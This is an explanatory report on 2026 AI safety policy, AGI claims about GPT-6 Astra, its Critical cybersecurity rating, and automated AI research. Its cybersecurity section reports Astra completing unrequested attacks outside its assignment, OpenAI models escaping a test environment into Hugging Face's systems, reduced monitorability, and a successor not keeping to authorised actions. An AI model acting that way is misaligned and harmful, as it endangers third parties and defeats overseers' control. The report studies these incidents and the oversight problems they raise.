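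Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on its drawbacks. Anthropic reported that its classifiers needed moderate extra computing and wrongly blocked a narrow range of harmless requests. Those are the company's own assessments, and the burden falls mostly on biologists. But if the assessments are roughly right, even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify the safeguards. The case would be weaker if the precaution had required Anthropic to withhold Opus 4.

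The trial provides little evidence about CB-2, because that threshold concerns expert teams and the participants were novices. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 on chemical weapons, users with more expertise got more out of the model. The trial is also a poor guide to current models. In *Section 2*, hugobowne summarizes a test from April 2026 in which written virology plans scored an average of 0.68 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.27 without AI. Plans made with Mythos Preview still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, a model from February. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to practical work.

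### What a crossing requires

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The release of Opus 4 didn't test this promise because the safeguards were ready. The promise mattered most for future thresholds whose safeguards might take years to develop.

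Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and won't promise to do alone. The table summarizes the requirements for biological and chemical weapons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
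|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2 | Apply equally strong protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security able to stop most operations by leading state hackers |

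The difference between the columns is much larger for CB-2. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it had already extended its classifiers to more biological research. If it had declared that the model had crossed CB-2, its own plan would have required little more than those classifiers and the advice to policymakers. The much more demanding security in the last column would have remained a recommendation. A declaration would have warned governments more clearly, but it would not have forced the company to hold back the model.

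Anthropic still promises in the policy to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined in the policy by their ability to automate AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 but not that threshold would not trigger either promise, however dangerous its biological abilities were. The company says it is free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider it.

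Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar exception, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

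thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. The argument about competition is strongest when rivals have equally capable models, because a pause then does little to keep the ability from attackers. It is weaker when one model is ahead, as Anthropic recognizes in its promise for that situation. A company that is only slightly ahead, or unsure of its lead, can still release its model under that promise, and such uncertainty is likely in a close race.

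## GPT-6 Astra, disputed as AGI and rated Critical in cybersecurity

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that day that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

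| | AGI claim | Critical rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Brockman, then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang | OpenAI |
| Condition | No stated test | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| Main evidence | Scores on unfamiliar games, skill at operating a computer | Scores on a hacking test, two real flaws found in browser software |
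| Result | No agreed action | Paused work, a delayed release and restricted access |

### Brockman's and Huang's claims

Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AI had reached AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to still have uneven abilities, but with a minimum level high enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

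He went further at the launch. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) includes a more cautious remark from the same day: "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Brockman added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model. He left users to decide whether it met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

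Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials. Brockman was also vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will agree on, like the panel vote that the Forecasting Research Institute asks its experts to forecast, and did not identify a definition that Astra meets.

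Huang was blunter, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center campus in Abilene, Texas. Huang had a financial interest in the claim because Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

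TechSpot noted that it was his second declaration of AGI that year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. A system could meet that definition by creating one such app, even if it failed at almost everything else.

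AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or standard of evidence in September. But The Next Web says Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or how to measure the difference.

Researchers who have long worked on general AI also disagreed in interviews for Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because learning language let them do an open-ended range of tasks. By his definition, Astra came years after the first AGI. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing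 he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most prominent evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. A player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions, explores it to work out the rules and goal, and plans a way to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game. The score depends on how much of the game a player completes and how few actions it needs.

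ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condense long conversations. The table shows results at each setting for how much Astra reasons before acting, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

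| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

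Preserving its reasoning helped Astra more than any increase in effort did. With the Provider Adapter harness, even the setting without extra reasoning scored 96.7%, well above the best result on the Standard harness. Business Standard compares preserving the reasoning to a person remembering what they have just tried. Without that memory, Astra probably had to work out many of the same things again. On games it solved with both harnesses, it processed 49% less text with the Provider Adapter.

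Even the lower score was a large advance. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had scored 30%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%.

OpenAI's choice of headline figure drew criticism. A draft announcement sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI also changed some other results after the launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of repeating tests with slightly different settings to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results suggest that OpenAI changed this score by switching from the maximum-effort result, 98.6%, to the high-effort result, 99.9%. Reporting the best of six settings is still a mild form of what Reuel and Hardy describe.

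ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public whom it had tested. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Leaving out people who failed a level probably made the median harder to beat. The result refuted ARC Prize's prediction that AI would keep needing more actions than people even when it could solve the games.

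The two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra does not meet that requirement. Brockman told Stratechery that how a system remembers things is a technical detail, as long as it can learn and adapt. People also keep their memories during the test, which supports using the Provider Adapter when comparing Astra with them. The higher score is also more relevant to misuse, because an attacker would choose whichever harness worked best.

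Even a perfect score with both harnesses would not show that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is an all-tasks definition based on learning. The games test exploration and planning, but they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A low score can show a gap between AI and people, but a perfect score would mean only that this test no longer detects one. ARC Prize made this point when it launched the benchmark, before Astra did well on it.

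Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, doubts that any single test could ever measure general intelligence. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improving AI. It designs each new version of its benchmark to reveal what current AI still can't do, so the series is useful for tracking progress but not for determining when AGI has arrived.

### Tests Astra had and had not taken

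On September 10 the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with AGI tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test of AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the first two tests in its comparison, the Imitation Game (Alan Turing's original version of the Turing test) and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. This may be too easy for current AI, because developers often can't trace why a large model produced a particular answer.

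Several other proposed tests can't be done through conversation or a computer screen alone. They include Wozniak's coffee test and the Robot Student Test, in which a robot would attend university like any other student. The Nilsson Employment Test measures whether AI can do the jobs people are paid to do, which makes it closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

Astra had mixed results on some tests of office work. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business processes. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

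Outside testing also found weaknesses. On a test by the company Artificial Analysis, based on work from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below where Sol had ranked, according to Live Science. It also did worse than Sol on tests of customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. So Astra was much better at unfamiliar games but apparently worse at some ordinary work.

The comparison also required separating Astra from OpenAI's other models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that software can check. Crediting Astra with the discovery would combine the abilities of two systems, which many definitions of AGI don't allow.

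### Eight tasks out of ten

The AGI Society's comparison also covers a rule that lets a system fail some of its tests. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

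| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its characters and plot; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
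| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

The bet handles some problems that other definitions don't. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges can also give credit for a task that AI could do but nobody has tried, perhaps because there is no money in it. A similar provision would have helped with the Metaculus question that still depends on an obsolete Turing test. The bet leaves out physical tasks, so slow progress in robotics can't keep it open.

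Allowing two failures makes the standard much easier to meet. Suppose a system is certain to pass the six tasks for ordinary adults and experts, and has an independent 30% chance of passing each of the other four. It would have a 35% chance of passing at least eight tasks, but less than a 1% chance of passing all ten.

The rule also sets a bar that probably no individual person could pass. A system that could do everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six and lose the bet. To reach eight, it would also need at least two achievements that few people ever manage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. It adds that Marcus had helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI that Hendrycks and his co-authors published, but turned to the harder list in the dispute about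 Astra.

Before the release, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if Astra managed even five of the ten tasks. He argued that success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in other fields, because software can check mathematical answers and generate unlimited practice problems.

After the launch, Marcus called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and praised the way it built explicit models of unfamiliar games. He said the main unknown was how robust that ability was. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. When Huang claimed three days later that AGI had arrived, Marcus called it a takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat" and said that Astra met only one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen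 Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Some of Astra's results are relevant to individual tasks, but none clearly meets a task's requirements. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, though they are smaller and simpler than commercial games. Converting the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, which requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. For legal briefs and biographies, the main obstacle is invented facts. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI's own tests gave 4.2%, down from 12.2%, so the two rates must measure different things. Both rates improved, but neither shows that Astra can write a legal brief without inventing a case.

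### From High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating was based on a much narrower question. The company first treated a model as High in this domain on February 5, 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, whose system card described the step as a precaution. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). By September 1, about seven months after it first treated a model as High, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

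A model rated Critical can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As with Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, a weakness in one step could keep a model below Critical.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from software flaws, compared with 78.5% for Sol. It had therefore reached the limit of this test as well as of ARC-AGI-3. During testing, Astra also discovered and used two unknown flaws in V8, the Google software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This gave OpenAI stronger evidence than the benchmark did, because V8 is a real product and nobody had told Astra that the flaws existed, whereas benchmark designers choose problems they know have solutions.

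The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs in a simulation, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

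These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI says Astra never went beyond its assigned task in the company's security evaluations, whereas Sol did in almost half the cases. The tests used different scenarios, and the institute counted completed attacks. A more skilled model could complete more of them without being more inclined to try. But the higher rate of completed attacks is a concern for anyone deciding on safeguards, whatever the explanation.

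In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After the incident, OpenAI delayed Astra's release, isolated its training environments further and added monitoring.

However, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Researchers can often detect a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but more capable models can do more with less written reasoning, or none. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight and called the decline serious, but said Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning needed for complex tasks.

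### What each verdict led to

OpenAI acted before it was certain about the cybersecurity rating. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls. It also paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so waiting for a final rating could have left the company without those safeguards when they were first needed.

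OpenAI released Astra despite the rating, first to a limited group of organizations. It planned to offer paying ChatGPT users, within days, a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Approved customers in a program called Daybreak could use Astra for common defensive work but not to develop attacks. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI could therefore restrict one dangerous ability while selling the rest of the model, though the restriction works only if users can't get around the refusals.

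Restricting access also hurts defenders, as Brockman argued in the Stratechery interview. He expects attackers to obtain similar abilities eventually, so defenders benefit from having them first. Withholding a model from everyone can waste that head start. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to look for flaws. This argument supports giving defenders early access, but OpenAI still has to decide whom to trust.

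No comparable decisions followed from the AGI claim. Brockman said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Nobody outside the company was responsible for confirming or rejecting his claim that AGI had arrived. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release, but that review was voluntary and did not amount to approval, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

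People who wanted OpenAI to slow down didn't need to settle whether Astra was AGI either. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for extreme caution. He argued that no AI company could control and monitor its models well enough to keep expanding them at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

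Later in September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

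## Automated AI research and the last human tasks

A model can be dangerous in cybersecurity even if it can't run a shop. Speeding up AI research takes a wider set of skills, because developing a new model requires many kinds of work. If AI does most of that work very quickly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work left to people limits how fast the research can go, so a system's weakest skills limit its effect. But research can run several times faster while people still do part of it, so a developer that waits to act until AI can do everything may respond long after the pace has changed.

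### The speed-up formula

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of them. If it does those tasks ten times as fast, they take 8 days. The other tasks still take 20, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of research time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster it does that work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in the 1960s to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

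| Share AI takes over | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI unlimited in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, research doubles in speed once AI takes over the tasks that used to fill about 56% of research time. People would still be doing the tasks that filled the other 44%. A weakest-link rule applied to the same tasks would show no change, because people would still do the slowest ones at human speed.

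The last human tasks therefore limit the acceleration but don't prevent it, and they matter more as AI gets faster. Automating the final 5% raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 10 if AI is ten times as fast as people, but from 16.8 to 100 if it is 100 times as fast.

The formula assumes a fixed set of tasks done one after another. If people could do their 20 days of work while AI did its 8, the project would take 20 days instead of 28, and the speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 5. The formula also leaves out new work that AI creates. If checking AI's output took ten days, the project would take 38 days, and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. The formula also assumes that AI's work is as good as the work it replaces and that people don't get faster at the tasks they keep. Time spent waiting for computers to finish an experiment counts as time that AI doesn't save, even though no person is working.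 Faster projects don't speed up progress by the same factor if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Companies can also change how they do research. If AI makes experiments cheap, a company might test a thousand mediocre ideas instead of choosing ten good ones, which would require less human judgment. The formula would then understate the effect because it treats the mix of work as fixed.

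### Weak links in economics

Economists ask the same question about whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace their subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In models of this kind, much depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If it is low, the tasks machines can't do are weak links that hold back growth, however productive machines become at everything else.

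The family of averages that Fourati applied to AGI scores also describes these cases. In the project where AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, output rises to 8.2 times its original level if one kind of work can perfectly replace another, because the ordinary mean applies. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the geometric mean gives 6.3 times. With an elasticity of one half, the harmonic mean gives 3.6 times, the same as the speed-up formula. If no substitution is possible, the minimum applies and output doesn't rise.

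That last result also holds only if people stay in their old jobs. If programmers whose work AI has taken over can help with the remaining tasks, research speeds up even when it needs every task in fixed proportions. Retraining could therefore ease the limit on research speed before AI can do any more tasks.

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing for experiments can replace each other, but its results were inconclusive. The highest possible speed-up also rises as the human share of research time falls. If companies halved that share from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, the limit would double each time, from 5 to 10 to 20 times, even though some human tasks would always remain.

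### Milestones that leave people different amounts of work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its own successor without people. This definition covers every task in AI research, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Other milestones require less. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the timelines update by Lifland and colleagues, calls its programming milestone the "automated coder". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a "research intern" and an "automated AI researcher", which the company hopes to build by March 2028. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on the pace of progress.

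| Milestone | Condition | Work people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools | All research work except programming |
| Research intern | AI carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Choosing, defining and directing the tasks |
| Automated AI researcher | AI advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | Supervision |
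| Anthropic's threshold | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress | Any amount compatible with the doubling |
| Full recursive self-improvement | AI designs and develops its own successor | None |

The automated coder is a milestone for one skill, so its effect on research depends on the share of research time spent on programming. Even an infinitely fast coder would only double the pace of research if programming takes half the time, and would increase it at most fivefold if programming takes 80%. Forecasters who expect an automated coder soon can therefore still disagree about how much it would speed up research.

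Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, regardless of which tasks people still do. It fits the danger better than a threshold that requires full automation, but it is harder to judge. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and subtract the effect of extra staff and computers. The doubling must also be sustained, so the company can confirm it only after the faster progress has lasted for some time.

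The verdict matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development cover only models with enough ability to automate AI research.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

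Claude led less than 1% of the work Anthropic measured in February and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the March share at 1%, so almost all of the rise happened in the five months from March to August.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal documents. The models may overrate work by systems like themselves, and they may give people too little credit for decisions made in conversation, which the documents may not record. Using the same method each month makes the trend more reliable than any single month's rating, unless a newer model gives higher ratings to the same work.

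Despite the rapid rise, Anthropic reported in its September system card that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The speed-up formula shows how both findings can be right. Claude leads 26% of the work. If it did that share ten times as fast and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if that share took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

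But Claude also collaborated on roughly another 64%. If it made that work about 1.7 times as fast, the combined speed-up would reach a factor of two. These figures are simplified because they equate shares of work with shares of time. They still suggest that how much Claude helps with shared work, which the index doesn't measure, could matter more than the share it leads.

Figures for code are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If programming took half of research time and went eight times as fast, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, since an engineer who merges eight times as much code may not get eight times as much programming done.

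According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, code review, one of the remaining human tasks, became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude produced so much code, and Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

A company can loosen the limit that human checking puts on the pace of AI research by having people check less, even if AI doesn't check as well. Anthropic already relies on automated monitors for the roughly 30,000 agents that work on its main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that one system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. People could not read all 100,000, so some automation is unavoidable. But if human checks limit the pace, competition gives companies a reason to reduce them. The limit on acceleration then depends partly on how much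 oversight companies choose to keep.

Anthropic also expects large gains while people remain in charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three scenarios from the company: progress stalls, people keep control of the direction while efficiency rises, or AI takes over its own development. Anthropic thinks it is in the second, in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each piece of work could then take at most 1% of the human time it takes now, or 0.1% at the higher figure, so people could hardly review most of it.

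### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal.

OpenAI supported the claim mostly with records of how its staff use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. AI agents in the research organization worked 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labor, but until June they had worked fewer hours than people. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some teams that helped colleagues fix failed experiments had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding its help sessions.

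Most of these figures measure activity. An agent that works for eight hours on a bad idea adds a full workday to the total. The company's supply of computers also grew. The drop in requests for help is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that agents solved problems that used to take an expert's time.

OpenAI also checked whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out sessions where the result was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over those months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours.

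Whether this meets the goal depends on the words "under human direction" in OpenAI's definition. A human intern who asks for help halfway through a task is still doing an intern's job, so interventions don't disqualify the system. But the definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help is acceptable. It also includes tasks that take a few days, while the published figure on interventions covers tasks of a day or less. The system has only partly met the goal, and OpenAI's definition was loose enough for the company to count the goal as met.

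No safeguard or payment depended on the verdict, so the loose wording did little harm. It would matter more if a regulator used the same words as a trigger for action. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could cite the interventions as proof that its system was not yet an intern.

OpenAI's researchers kept mainly the decisions about what to do. They still set priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort, as the formula implies. In the 100-day project, the share of time spent on human tasks rises from 20% to 71% (20 of 28 days).

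The company nevertheless says its findings fit many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Naam reads OpenAI's internal data more skeptically, because the length of real research tasks that its models reliably complete grew much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. Both could be true, since agents that do short tasks well can save researchers a lot of time without getting much better at long ones.

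### Two research questions without published answers

It is hard to tell from a company's internal records what an agent would do without the company's researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

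One research question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a tabular model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for the chips that ran its experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

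The research itself was poor. The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on weak data. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Mollick's agents similarly answered every criticism with another analysis.

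In the speed-up formula, weak judgment slows research only through the time spent on judgment. It did more harm in the two papers, where a bad choice of direction made days of competent engineering nearly worthless. The same engineering could have saved weeks if a good researcher had chosen the direction. An agent that would fail alone can therefore still speed up a company's research considerably by doing the engineering.

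Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. Later models may do better.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended questions. If companies make most of their progress by improving a score that a computer can check, agents could already contribute to much of it. Agents' judgment may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the agents in the two case studies did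 worst at recognizing that a whole project had failed, which may be harder than choosing its next step.

AI reviewers might help close the gap. If a model can recognize bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its reviews as a reward in training. The two case studies can't show whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

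### Whether progress is feeding itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an acceleration that continues by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call progress *self-sustaining* if it keeps accelerating without any growth in human labor, computing for training or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The process sustains itself if each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. In their main model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

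return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The points are from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The return to research compares how quickly algorithms improve with how quickly the effort spent on them grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The last number, about 6.5, is how many points the index rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

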